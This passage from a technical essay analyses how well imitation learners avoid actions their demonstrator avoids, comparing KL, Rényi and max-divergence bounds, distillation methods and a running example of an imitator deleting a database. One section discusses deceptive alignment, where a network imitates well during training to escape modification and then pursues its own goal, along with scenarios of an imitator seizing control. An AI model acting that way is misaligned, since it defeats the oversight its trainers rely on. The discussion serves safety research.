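where D² compares whole episodes. A short calculation produces this bound. For a candidate m, the average of √(m/d) over the demonstrator's episodes is at most 1 − D²/2. Over n independent episodes, the average of the product of these factors is therefore at most (1 − D²/2)^n, which is below e^(−nD²/2). For m to have a log loss as low as the demonstrator's, the product has to be at least 1, and by Markov's inequality this happens with probability at most e^(−nD²/2). Adding up over all |Π| candidates and setting the total to δ gives the formula.

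If p = 0, then b ≤ D², which caps the probability that the imitator causes B at any point in an episode. With 2^100 candidates, a million recorded episodes and δ = 0.01, the cap is about 0.00015, or one episode in 6,800. This is a useful guarantee against frequent failures, but lowering the cap to one in a billion would take about 148 billion recorded episodes.

The number of steps H doesn't appear in the formula. This was the surprise in the result, because researchers had long believed that errors compound once an imitator leaves the demonstrator's histories. The standard analysis of behavioural cloning accordingly had a factor of H in its bound on lost reward. Foster and colleagues remove it for a deterministic demonstrator by comparing whole episodes. Until the imitator and the demonstrator first disagree, their histories are identical, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the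 episode is the same whichever of them is acting. If total reward lies between 0 and R, the imitator's expected reward then falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

Length can still matter through |Π|. A transformer uses the same parameters at every step, so its list of candidates need not grow with H. If a learner fits a separate policy for each step, ln|Π| grows in proportion to H. For a demonstrator who acts at random, like the administrator, the bound on lost reward shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n instead of 1/n, but the cap on an avoided event's probability does not change.

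The reward has to be bounded because the guarantee is proportional to R. In the example with a million episodes, the guarantee allows an expected loss of about 0.0006·R per episode. That is negligible if the worst outcome is as bad as losing one game, but it amounts to 600,000 lost games per episode if the worst outcome is as bad as losing a billion.

A better learner cannot improve the rate much. Foster and colleagues construct problems with only two states, two actions and two candidate demonstrators in which every imitation method loses at least a constant times H/n in expected reward, when each step can earn up to 1. This includes methods that let the imitator act and ask the demonstrator what it would have done at each step.

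Their experiments support the claim about episode length. In a simulated walking task and in the Atari game BeamRider, the imitator's shortfall in reward did not grow with longer episodes. It did grow in a language task that required closing brackets in the right order, but there the demonstrator network also had to be more complex for longer sequences, as measured by the size of its weights. All the experiments measured average reward, so they provide no evidence about rare actions.

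### When the demonstrator is not among the candidates

The guarantee depends on realizability. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption and ask how close the chosen policy comes to the best one available. They find cases in which the best candidate has a squared Hellinger distance of ε², but log loss selects one whose squared distance is of order ε²·H. With ε² = 10^-6 and episodes of H = 10,000 steps, the selected policy's squared distance may be about 0.01, as may the cap on B. In the worst case log loss fails completely, because a candidate that gives zero probability to a single recorded action has infinite loss, however good it is elsewhere.

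Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no method that adds up a loss for each step can avoid the factor H. A method that compares whole sequences can avoid it, but must solve a nested optimisation problem that is impractical for large models. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they show that no efficient algorithm can come close to removing the dependence on length for a simplified class of language models.

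*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) measures the same errors by the forward KL of the whole sequence. Under this measure, the penalty for lacking a perfect candidate no longer grows with sequence length, but the error from having too few examples does, roughly in proportion to H/n, even when the demonstrator is among the candidates (the realizable case). For long episodes in that case, the Hellinger guarantee therefore gives a lower cap on B than 1 − e^−ε does.

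Realizability fails in one way that matters directly for restraint. Most networks choose actions through a softmax, a formula that gives every available action a positive probability. A demonstrator who never deletes anything is then not strictly in the class, although some network may come very close. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) has a guarantee for this situation, with an extra term for the best candidate g:

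2 ln( 1 + χ²(d||g) ), where χ²(d||g) = Σ d(x)²/g(x) − 1

If g copies the demonstrator perfectly except for a probability b on B, this term equals −2 ln(1 − b), or about 2b when b is small. The guarantee therefore includes about twice the probability that the best available network gives to deletion, and no amount of data reduces this term.

Work since 2024 still builds on the realizable guarantee. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), which deals with noisy feedback from the demonstrator, includes a version in which D², averaged over possible records, is at most of order ln(n·|Π|)/n.

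The guarantee also assumes that the imitator will work in the environment that produced the record, because it caps an average over the situations that normally arise there. If one episode in a million involves a power failure, an imitator that deletes the database in every power failure has b = 10^-6, well within the cap in the example. The guarantee would not cover that imitator at a site with daily power failures.

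### Rival models that the record has not refuted

For a Bayesian mixture, the limit of 1 − w(d|h) on actions the demonstrator avoids extends to events that the demonstrator causes rarely. With p now standing for d(B|h),

ξ(B|h) = w(d|h)·p + Σ w(ν|h)·ν(B|h) ≤ w(d|h)·p + 1 − w(d|h)

where the sum runs over the candidates ν other than d. The inequality holds because no candidate can give B a probability above 1, and it becomes an equality if every rival is certain to do B. Any excess over p therefore comes from rivals that the learner still believes in. To push the cap below one in a billion for an event the demonstrator never causes, the demonstrator's posterior weight would have to be within a billionth of 1.

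More data does not necessarily lower the probability of an avoided action, because data from ordinary faults cannot lower the weight of a rival that differs from the administrator only during power failures. Suppose the true administrator has a prior weight of 0.9, and such a rival, which is certain to delete the database in the first power failure, has 0.1. Call the power failure context C and the deletion B.

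After a million ordinary faults, the weights are still 0.9 and 0.1. When the power then fails, the mixture gives deletion a probability of 0.1. The real administrator does something else, and the mixture's excess loss at that step is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats. The rival gave the administrator's action no probability, so its weight drops to zero and the mixture no longer gives deletion any probability.

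Averaged over the million steps, the excess loss is about 10^-7 nats per step. An evaluator who put this average into the formula 1 − e^−ε would conclude that the imitator had at most a one-in-ten-million chance of deleting the database at the power failure. The true probability is 0.1, a million times higher. The average is misleading because the entire loss falls on that one step. Applied to the whole run's KL of 0.105 nats, the formula correctly gives a cap of 0.1.

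Maximum likelihood does no better here. The two candidates have the same log loss on the record, so the learner must choose between them on some other basis. If it chooses the rival, deletion is certain in the first power failure.

The prior determines how much weight such a rival gets. Cohen and colleagues show in the 2024 paper that rivals like this are easy to construct. One can add to any candidate's program a clause that switches to some other policy once event E has happened. If the clause takes Δ bits and the prior halves the weight for each bit, the modified candidate keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight until E occurs. The 0.1 in the example corresponds to a clause of only about 3 bits, which is unrealistically short. With 20 bits the rival has about a millionth of the original's weight, and with 100 bits about 10^-30.

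Cohen and colleagues write that simple behaviours foreign to the demonstrator are "fairly unlikely to appear when sampling directly from the imitator". They worry about a system that searches for such behaviours instead of sampling directly. But a rival doesn't have to contain anything exotic. "Careful, except when the power is out" describes some real people, and a prior learned from human behaviour could reasonably give it a probability of more than one in a million.

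### The argument that advanced imitation is probably safe

Cohen and Hutter published the opposing case in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would be "an extremely poor imitation of any human", and anyone could tell it apart from a human. An advanced imitator will probably imitate well, so it will probably not do this. They conclude that regulators can safely treat imitation learners differently from agents that plan over the long term.

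The power failure example casts doubt on the inference from "imitates well" to "will not do this". The mixture in that example imitates perfectly for a million steps and would be easy to distinguish from the administrator only at the moment of deletion. Poor imitation increases log loss only in situations that the record covers. The record of human behaviour contains no one who was able to seize total control and declined, so the relevant context for this event is new by definition. The second half of the premise, that few people would accept extinction, is a very plausible judgment about what humans would do in that context, but the learner still has to reach it by generalising.

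A takeover that needs many steps can still have a non-negligible probability if the mixture also updates on its own actions. Once the imitator takes one action that the true demonstrator would never take, the demonstrator's posterior weight is zero. In the two-candidate example, the rival then has all the weight and determines every later action, so the probability of the full sequence is 0.1 rather than a product of many small probabilities.

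Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper replies to six arguments that imitation is dangerous, and some of the replies address the rival. The most relevant is their reply to David Krueger, who had suggested that an imitator might learn to achieve a goal optimally instead of as a human would. They answer that a predictor has to account for the whole dataset, and that a model which acts like a human in most contexts but optimally in a few special ones is "curiously cumbersome". If the special contexts are in the record, the data rule out this model, because even very thorough human work is easy to distinguish from taking over the world to make sure of a result. If the context is new, the reply depends on how much the extra clause lowers the model's prior weight, which is a claim about Δ, and they give no number for it.

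Cohen and Hutter's reply to Paul Christiano has the same structure. He described a rival model in which intelligent beings in another universe broadcast accurate predictions of human behaviour to gain the predictor's trust, then insert a well-timed mistake. Cohen and Hutter respond that these beings would have to draw our world from some distribution over worlds worth exploiting, and that a model which draws from that distribution directly is simpler. If so, the simpler model gets most of the weight. Each extra bit needed to describe the beings' model halves its share, so a 30-bit advantage for the simpler model would leave the beings' model about a billionth. Nobody has counted the bits, and Cohen and Hutter show only which of the two models is more plausible.

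The deceptive alignment argument, from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is almost the same as the power-failure example, with deployment as the new context. In it, a goal-directed process inside the network imitates well during training so that training won't change it, and pursues its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter object that a process that exists only because it helps prediction doesn't need to believe in a world that continues after the network's next update. They also argue that its only useful job during training is to approve the output of the part that imitates. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so they expect training to replace the process or put its parameters to better use.

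The second objection is that gradient descent might erode machinery that contributes nothing, whereas the Bayesian mixture reduces a candidate's weight only for wrong predictions. Gradient descent could therefore remove a rival that predicts perfectly. But Cohen and Hutter say that this is "not a knockdown argument". It depends on the network's architecture, and sharing parameters between the two parts complicates it. It also concerns a scheming process, and a model of an administrator who is careless in power failures contains no such process.

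Another reply addresses Gwern Branwen's scenario, in which an imitator takes itself to be a character in a story about a superintelligent AI and acts accordingly. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author doesn't know how to take over the real world, so a faithful continuation of such a story contains no plan that would work. This is a good reason to expect an imitator to be less likely to cause harms beyond human ability than harms well within it, such as deleting a database or sending an irreversible payment.

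Their two remaining replies concern planning processes inside the imitator. One is that such a process would probably have a simple model in which its choices affect only the computation it belongs to. The other is that computing a plan does not carry it out. Both make one kind of rival less plausible, but again neither quantifies its weight. Together, the replies justify a low estimate for one extreme event, and even there the paper's title says only "probably". They do not provide a value of 1 − w(d|h) that an evaluator could use in the mixture inequality, and they do not cover most avoided events.

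Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) takes a position between the two sides. He suspects that imitation with very large neural networks is not safe by default, but believes some safe imitation algorithm should exist. His concern comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that predicting a person is harder than behaving like one. A simulation of the person produces one action per run, but a predictor has to assign a probability to every possible action, which may take many runs of the simulation. Training might therefore favour a predictor that is smarter than the person and works differently, and nothing ensures that such a predictor would act like the person in a new situation.

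For a person whose next action is fully determined, the two tasks are equally hard. Wyeth therefore proposes giving the learner recordings of the person's brain activity, which would make the next action much easier to predict. The recordings would become increasingly outdated during training, so that the learner could not read off a decision already made. He would also train the learner from scratch rather than from a large pretrained model, so that it would not begin much smarter than the person.

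None of this would refute the rival in the example, because the rival matches the administrator on every ordinary fault, whatever extra information comes with it. But it could make the rival less plausible to the learner. If the imitator works by simulating one person's brain, its behaviour in a power failure comes from the same simulation as the rest of its behaviour, while the rival needs an additional rule for that case. It is an open question whether trained networks would favour the simulation, and Wyeth says his plan relies mostly on "a good theory of generalization for imitation learners".

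## Choosing a divergence that limits avoided actions

Forward KL leaves an additive term in every upper bound on b, because an imitator can give probability to an avoided action by slightly lowering the probability of everything else. Other divergences penalise the avoided action itself. To compare them, we can limit each one to 0.01 nats and compute how large b can be when the demonstrator causes B with probability p = 10^-9.

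### Caps at the same budget

Most of the candidates belong to one family, whose properties van Erven and Harremoës (2012) collect in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*. A Rényi divergence has a setting α, called its order. With the imitator first and the demonstrator second, it is

D_α(m||d) = ln( Σ m(x)^α · d(x)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1)

The formula is undefined at α = 1, but its limit there is reverse KL. At α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² = Σ (m(x) − d(x))²/d(x) is the chi-squared divergence. As α goes to infinity it becomes the max-divergence, the logarithm of the largest ratio m(x)/d(x). The divergence never decreases as α increases, so a bound of 0.01 nats is stricter at a higher α. Merging outcomes never increases the divergence at any α, so we again need only two outcomes, B and "not B".

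For reverse KL, the largest b solves

b ln(b/p) + (1 − b) ln( (1 − b)/(1 − p) ) = 0.01

When b and p are both small, the second term is close to −b, so b · (ln(b/p) − 1) ≈ 0.01, which gives b ≈ 7.9 × 10^-4. The ratio b/p is then about 790,000, but its logarithm is only 13.6.

For order 2, write m − d as √d times (m − d)/√d and sum over the outcomes in B. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares) then gives

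(b − p)² ≤ p · χ², and so b ≤ p + √(p·χ²)

A budget of 0.01 nats means χ² ≤ e^0.01 − 1 = 0.01005, so b is at most about 3.2 × 10^-6.

Max-divergence bounds b directly, without a separate inequality. If no single outcome is more than e^0.01 times as likely under m as under d, then the same limit applies to every event, so b ≤ 1.01 × 10^-9.

| Divergence held to 0.01 nats | Largest b, p = 10^-9 | b ÷ p | Largest b, p = 10^-18 | Largest b, p = 0 |
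|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.00995 | 10 million | 0.00995 | 0.00995 |
| Reverse KL | 7.9 × 10^-4 | 790,000 | 3.1 × 10^-4 | 0 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 3.2 × 10^-6 | 3,200 | 1.0 × 10^-10 | 0 |
| Rényi, order 10 | 6.3 × 10^-9 | 6.3 | 5.0 × 10^-17 | 0 |
| Max-divergence | 1.01 × 10^-9 | 1.01 | 1.01 × 10^-18 | 0 |

A finite reverse KL rules out any action to which the demonstrator gives exactly zero probability. It only weakly limits actions that are merely rare, because the cap depends on p only through a logarithm. Making B a billion times rarer, from 10^-9 to 10^-18, lowers the cap by a factor of 2.6. This weakness matters when the demonstrator is a neural network, because a softmax gives every action a positive probability, so the strict prohibition never applies.

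At any finite order, the ratio b/p can still grow without limit as p shrinks, roughly as p^(−1/α). Only max-divergence bounds this ratio by one constant for all events. A max-divergence budget of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, keeps b below 2p for every event. When p = 10^-9, reverse KL needs a budget of about 4 × 10^-10 nats to give the same bound, which is too small to verify by measuring a loss.

A high order does not help if the two policies are swapped. The max-divergence is then the logarithm of the largest ratio d(x)/m(x), which dominance bounds by ln(1/w(d)) for the Bayesian mixture. Even a bound of 0.01 nats would only guarantee that the imitator gives each outcome at least 99% of the demonstrator's probability. The remaining 1% could all go to B, so the cap on B's probability would again be 0.00995.

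The budget also has to cover the whole episode. A max-divergence of 0.01 nats per action lets the probability ratio grow by a factor of e^0.01 at every step, so after 1,000 actions it can reach e^10, or about 22,000. An event that the demonstrator causes in one episode in a billion could then happen in one in 45,000. Log loss cannot bound max-divergence, and the learners that come close to such a bound have to decline to act when they are unsure.

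### Left or right of the obstacle

Textbooks usually describe the two directions of KL by the shape of the policy each produces. Suppose a driver avoids an obstacle by steering 10 degrees left half the time and 10 degrees right the other half. These two clusters of likely actions are called modes. The imitator can only represent a narrow bell curve of fixed width around a single angle.

The log loss of such a curve grows with the squared distance between its centre and each recorded angle, so maximum likelihood puts the centre at the average of the left and right angles, which is straight ahead, into the obstacle. This tendency to spread over or average everything the demonstrator does is called mass-covering (or mode-covering). Reverse KL instead includes the average of −ln d(a) over the imitator's own actions, and this term is very large for angles the driver never chooses. The best curve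 therefore covers only one of the two modes, so researchers call reverse KL mode-seeking.

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) is built around this example. It argues that when several ways of doing a task are equally good, an imitator needs only one of them, and that reverse KL fails more safely than the alternatives. Its simplest test has three actions. The expert takes a or b with equal probability and never takes c. The imitator must always take a, always take b, or follow a blend M that takes a and b equally often and otherwise takes c. The numbers below are for a version of M that takes c 40% of the time. They include the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of m and d from the midpoint between them.

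| Policy | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | infinite | 0.216 | 0.693 |
| M (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.511 | 0.164 | infinite |

Forward KL favours M no matter how often M takes c, as long as M sometimes takes a and b. Jensen–Shannon favours M when c makes up less than half of M's actions. Ke and colleagues compared the policies over a range of values for M and found that reverse KL selected a single mode over most of that range. In a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre square, the policy that exactly minimised reverse KL went round the centre, while forward KL and Jensen–Shannon selected policies that blended the expert's two routes. They found the same pattern when they trained policies by gradient steps instead of checking every candidate.

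Their larger experiments, on simulated walking and reaching robots, provide less support. The experts were reinforcement-learning policies with a single mode, so the experiments did not test which mode an imitator would keep. Training also got stuck until they mixed in the true reward, which an imitator normally doesn't have, with a weight of 0.2. With that help, the reverse-KL method earned more reward than the Jensen–Shannon method on three tasks and about the same on three others.

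### When the two directions agree

A policy that can choose freely among left, straight and right need not crash, because it can copy the driver exactly, which makes both divergences zero. More generally, if the class of models contains the demonstrator and training finds the best model, the direction of the divergence makes no difference. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) adds that near this optimum the two directions have the same gradient to first order, so training follows the same path under either.

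Both conditions often fail in practice. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that when a small model copies a much larger one over a large vocabulary, its capacity is too limited and its optimisation is inexact. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) reports that even when a model could represent the target fully, reverse KL can move probability to a subset of the target's likely categories within a few gradient steps, so the model can look mode-seeking if training stops early.

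The first-order argument requires m(a)/d(a) to be close to 1 for every action, which for avoided actions is a much stronger condition than "near the optimum" suggests. The imitator that deletes the database 1% of the time, when the administrator does so once in a billion faults, has a forward KL of only 0.01 nats and a reverse KL of 0.15, but its order-2 divergence is 11.5 and its max-divergence is 16.1. This imitator has nearly converged by the usual standard, but the choice of divergence still matters a great deal.

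The two directions of KL also differ when data is limited. An administrator who has handled 500 faults without deleting anything may still delete once in a thousand faults. If so, an imitator that deletes 1% of the time has a modest reverse KL, but its reverse KL is infinite if the administrator never deletes. Reverse KL to the recorded frequencies is infinite whenever the imitator gives any probability to an unrecorded action, even a harmless one that the administrator hadn't needed yet. Ke and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about the expert, a finite sample supports no finite upper bound on reverse KL.

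### Estimating the ratio with a discriminator

To compute log loss, a learner evaluates its own probabilities on the demonstrator's recorded actions. To compute reverse KL, it needs the probability that the demonstrator would have taken each action the imitator takes, which a record of actions does not contain.

Adversarial imitation learning estimates it indirectly. A second network, the discriminator, compares samples from the two policies and learns to tell them apart. Ke and colleagues, and *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019), use a general formula for turning this comparison into an estimate of a divergence. For reverse KL it amounts to

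KL(m||d) ≥ 1 + Σ m(a) ln s(a) − Σ d(a) s(a)

for any positive function s. The proof uses only the fact that ln r is at most r − 1, applied to r = s(a)·d(a)/m(a) and averaged over the imitator's actions. The two sides are equal when s(a) = m(a)/d(a). Both sums are averages over samples, one from each policy, so the learner can estimate them without knowing d. The discriminator adjusts s to raise the right-hand side, and the imitator changes its behaviour to lower it.

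*Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) links Jensen–Shannon divergence to GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) and reverse KL to AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning). Jensen–Shannon is a poor choice for limiting events the demonstrator avoids, even when it is estimated perfectly. If the demonstrator never causes B, a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.01 nats still allows the imitator to cause B with probability nearly 3%, about three times the cap from a forward KL of the same size.

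The weakness of reverse KL is that it is hard to estimate from samples. Suppose both policies supply 100,000 actions, and the imitator deletes the database with probability 7.9 × 10^-4. Its sample contains about 79 deletions and the administrator's contains none. The last sum then places no limit on s for deletion, so a sufficiently flexible discriminator can push the estimate to infinity. The same would happen with a harmless action that the administrator takes once in a million faults. A less flexible discriminator generalises from similar actions and produces a finite estimate, but that estimate may be far too low. Ke and colleagues warn that the ideal s is unbounded and that learning it accurately may take exponentially many samples.

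If the imitator deletes the database once in a million faults, its own 100,000 actions will probably not include a deletion, so the discriminator gets no signal about deletions. And because the formula bounds reverse KL from below, a small estimate doesn't guarantee that the true value is small. Ke and colleagues loosen the bound further by comparing how often each policy visits a state and takes an action there, averaged over the episode, instead of comparing whole episodes. They prove that the divergence between these averages is never larger than the one between whole episodes.

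### Reading a teacher's probabilities

When the demonstrator is a neural network, d does not have to be estimated. In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network, which is usually larger. After the student generates text, the teacher can compute the probability it would have given each token, including tokens it would almost never produce. Training on text generated by the student is called on-policy distillation.

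Why should the student write the text? Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, explain the custom by splitting the reverse KL of a whole response into steps:

KL(m||d) = Σ_t E[ KL( m(·|h_t) || d(·|h_t) ) ]

where h_t is now the text before step t and the average is over text written by the student. The forward KL of a whole response splits in the same way, but over text written by the teacher. At a single step, however, one can combine either direction with either source of text, so there are four possible training methods.

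A teacher can also be queried about situations missing from the human record. If the training prompts include power failures, the teacher's probabilities show how it would respond to them, so training penalizes a rival that handles them carelessly. This works only for situations that somebody thought to include in the prompts.

With all the probabilities available, both directions of KL push an avoided action down. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, give the gradient for each token's logit, the score that the softmax turns into a probability:

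forward KL: m(a) − d(a)

reverse KL: m(a) · ( ln( m(a)/d(a) ) − KL(m||d) )

Suppose an imitator deletes the database 1% of the time and its teacher does so once in a billion faults. The forward KL gradient is then 0.01 and the reverse KL gradient is 0.16. The 16-fold increase is useful, but both gradients shrink roughly in proportion to m(a), the imitator's probability of deleting the database, as the imitator's error gets smaller.

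Many implementations do not use all the probabilities. A language model's vocabulary is large, and *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) notes that people use sampled tokens or only the most likely ones because a full comparison takes a lot of computation. With sampled tokens, an action that the student takes once in a million steps contributes nothing until it is sampled. *E²-OPSD* (2026) treats the teacher's most likely tokens individually and puts all remaining probability into one "tail bucket".

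Such a bucket can hide the errors that matter for safety. Suppose the teacher gives its unlikely tokens a total probability of 0.001. Nearly all of these tokens are harmless variants, but one starts a deletion and has probability 10^-9. A student could match the likely tokens perfectly and put the whole 0.001 on the deletion token. The measured divergence would be zero, even though the student's deletion probability would be a million times too high and the true reverse KL would be 0.014 nats. Some methods instead discard the tail and rescale the probabilities of the likely tokens to sum to 1. With these methods, the loss does not even depend on how much total probability the student gives to the tail.

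Zucchet and Linderman describe another option, which builds the list from the student's most likely tokens. An avoided token then gets its own term once the student ranks it highly enough. They tested how these choices affect the spread of the student's probabilities, but not how they affect rare tokens.

Even a full comparison limits the student's probability for B only relative to the teacher's. If the teacher was trained with log loss on human text, its probability for B may be far above the human one, and the student will learn that higher probability.

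### Asking the demonstrator

Ke and colleagues also consider an interactive expert, whom the learner can consult about the states the imitator reaches. If the expert could state the probability π(a|s) of any action in any state, the learner could compute reverse KL directly. If the expert only supplies actions, the learner has to estimate the ratio m/d, but for one state at a time. They show that this is easier than comparing states and actions together.

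One of their methods minimises an upper bound on reverse KL, the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of m(a)/d(a) − 1 over the imitator's actions. If a learner could keep this divergence below 0.01, the order-2 cap on b would apply, which is 3.2 × 10^-6 instead of 7.9 × 10^-4.

A human expert can't supply the numbers this requires. No administrator can say whether their probability of deleting a database is one in a million or one in a billion, and observing the difference would take millions of repetitions of the same fault. People can more easily say whether they would ever do it. If they understand the situation and are right about themselves, an answer of "never" is stronger evidence than thousands of recorded actions without a deletion. But they are asked only if the imitator proposes the deletion while somebody is checking, which takes about a million proposals on average at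 b = 10^-6.

Ke and colleagues suggest using side information where it exists. If we know that the expert avoids obstacles, we can add a penalty for hitting them instead of inferring the rule from samples. For deletions, an engineer could block the command. This works only for avoided events that somebody has listed.

### Forward and reverse KL in language models

Several 2026 experiments separated the effect of KL direction from the effect of the text's source. Zhao and colleagues distilled Qwen3 teachers with 4 and 8 billion parameters into a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems. They measured average accuracy over several attempts at each problem (Avg@k) and the share of problems solved in at least one attempt (Pass@k).

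Reverse KL raised average accuracy by 2.45 percentage points overall, by 3.68 when training used the first 128 tokens of each response (short training) and by 1.21 when it used up to 4,096 (long training). On the MATH500 benchmark, with the 4-billion-parameter teacher, short training and student-written text, accuracy was 42.65% with reverse KL and 34.31% with forward KL. Pass@k was nearly the same for both after short training and, on average, lower with reverse KL after long training. Long training with reverse KL also brought the student's entropy close to zero, so its choice of each token had almost no variety.

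Reinforcement learning then reversed the ranking. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher and long training, the reverse-KL student fell from about 45% to about 36% on MATH500, while the forward-KL student rose from about 40% to about 45%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the reverse-KL student's lack of variety, which limits exploration.

Piskorz and colleagues found no accuracy advantage for reverse KL. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, running each configuration three times. Forward KL reached 71–73% accuracy at both learning rates they tried, regardless of which model generated the text, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. Forward KL also produced larger gains in Pass@k, as Zhao and colleagues had found.

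The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement about accuracy. Piskorz and colleagues found that reverse KL was very sensitive to it, and the two rates they used were 20 and 100 times Zhao and colleagues' rate. The tasks, models and amount of training also differed, so this is a guess. An engineer can't yet assume that either direction will give the more accurate student.

Zucchet and Linderman studied entropy instead of accuracy, and found an exact relationship for forward KL. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a number slightly above or below 1 makes its predictions sharper or flatter. At the end of training, no such change can lower the loss any further, and setting the derivative to zero gives

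H(m) = H(d) + KL(d||m)

on average over the training data. A student trained with forward KL is therefore more spread out than its teacher by exactly the divergence that training failed to remove. The right-hand side is also the average log loss, so the student's entropy should equal its loss. They checked this on the OLMo 2 family of language models, both after pretraining and after fine-tuning, and it held closely on the data each model had last trained on.

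They infer that pretrained models tend to put probability on tokens that don't occur in the data, rather than being overconfident about likely tokens. That would weaken restraint, but entropy alone can't establish it, because a model can also gain entropy by evening out the probabilities of tokens that do occur in the data. An evaluator who knows only H(m) and the log loss, which are equal, also can't tell how much of either is divergence.

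Their results for reverse KL complicate the mode-seeking account. In a small artificial model, reverse KL made the student less spread out than its teacher as long as the task was manageable. When the student had too many contexts to memorise, or the teacher spread its probability over too many tokens, reverse KL made the student more spread out. The reason is visible if we write reverse KL as

KL(m||d) = −Σ m(a) ln d(a) − H(m)

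The first term of reverse KL keeps the student away from tokens the teacher avoids. When the teacher's probabilities are nearly flat, this term hardly varies, and the second term, which rewards entropy, dominates. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) similarly treats mode-seeking as only one of the forces that reverse KL balances.

Zucchet and Linderman did not see this reversal in the average entropy of real language models, though they expect it in some contexts. They distilled Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, with one run per configuration. For every teacher, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, and the source of the text had an effect two to three times smaller. The two directions are also easy to confuse. Zucchet and Linderman found that one self-distillation paper reports using reverse KL while its code uses forward KL.

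These experiments measure accuracy, variety and entropy over ordinary responses. An action with probability 10^-4 has almost no effect on any of these measures, so the experiments show how reverse KL changes common behaviour, but we still have to work out its effect on avoided actions from the formulas.

### What an upper bound allows the imitator to leave out

The loss of variety follows from the definition. If the imitator never does anything in a set Q, to which the demonstrator gives probability q, but otherwise copies the demonstrator perfectly, it gives everything outside Q 1/(1 − q) times the demonstrator's probability. Van Erven and Harremoës show that for such a policy every Rényi divergence, from reverse KL up to max-divergence, equals −ln(1 − q). Similarly, adding an avoided event gave a forward KL of −ln(1 − b).

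A max-divergence budget of 0.01 nats therefore lets the imitator drop anything that makes up less than about 1% of the demonstrator's behaviour. With a budget of 0.69 nats it can drop half, which is what the imitator that always restarts does. In the coverage profile from earlier, half of the administrator's behaviour is infinitely rarer under that imitator, so best-of-N sampling could never find a rollback.

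The omitted behaviour might be a precaution. Suppose the administrator phones a colleague before acting in 0.5% of faults, with no fixed pattern. An imitator that never phones has a max-divergence of only 0.005 nats. If the administrator instead phones in every power failure, then a power failure without a phone call has p = 0, and any finite max-divergence requires b = 0 as well. A max-divergence bound therefore preserves a firm rule, however rarely it applies, but may not preserve an occasional habit.

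Engineers who want both variety and restraint often mix forward and reverse KL. Zhao and colleagues found that long training needed a high weight on forward KL to prevent entropy collapse, and that this weight caused little or no loss of accuracy. A mixture still limits the probability of events. If the loss is half forward and half reverse KL and totals 0.01 nats, reverse KL is at most 0.02 nats, so an event with p = 0 remains impossible. If the weight on reverse KL is only 10% and the total is the same, reverse KL can reach 0.1 nats, and the cap for an event with p = 10^-9 rises to about 0.7%.

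### Learning what is correct instead

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* drops the goal of matching the demonstrator's probabilities. Joshi, Li and colleagues argue that a system answering questions needs only one good answer, and that it is often easier to describe what makes an answer correct than how a particular expert chooses among correct answers. They therefore assume that the true standard of correctness belongs to a limited list of reward functions, whereas Foster and colleagues assume that the demonstrator belongs to a limited list of policies.

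Maximum likelihood can fail under this assumption. For example, an administrator's responses to faults might be judged by one of two standards. The strict standard allows only a restart, while the lax one also allows a deletion. The strict standard is the true one and the administrator always restarts, so every recorded action fits both. Maximum likelihood over all policies that satisfy either standard may then pick a policy that restarts in the recorded faults and deletes in all others. If the faults are varied enough that most new ones are unlike any in the record, this policy is almost always wrong, however long the record is.

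Shrinking the list of policies doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each standard comes with a single policy, which chooses uniformly among the answers that standard accepts. The expert always gives answer 1. The true standard accepts answer 1 and 100 others, while a false one accepts answer 1 and 99 wrong answers. The false policy gives answer 1 a probability of 1/100 and the true policy gives it 1/101, so maximum likelihood always chooses the false policy, which is right 1% of the time. Maximum likelihood fails here because the list doesn't contain the expert's actual policy.

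Their alternative is a weighted vote among the standards. For each question, the learner gives the answer that standards with the most total weight accept. It then sees the expert's answer and updates the weights as follows:

- a standard that rejects the expert's answer drops to zero;
- a standard that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's doubles;
- a standard that accepts both keeps its weight.

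The learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, where R is the list of standards, even though it gets no feedback on whether its own answers are correct. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true standard, which starts at 1. The total weight starts at |R| and never grows. This is because the learner's answer has at least as much support as the expert's, so the weight that doubles is never more than the weight that drops to zero.

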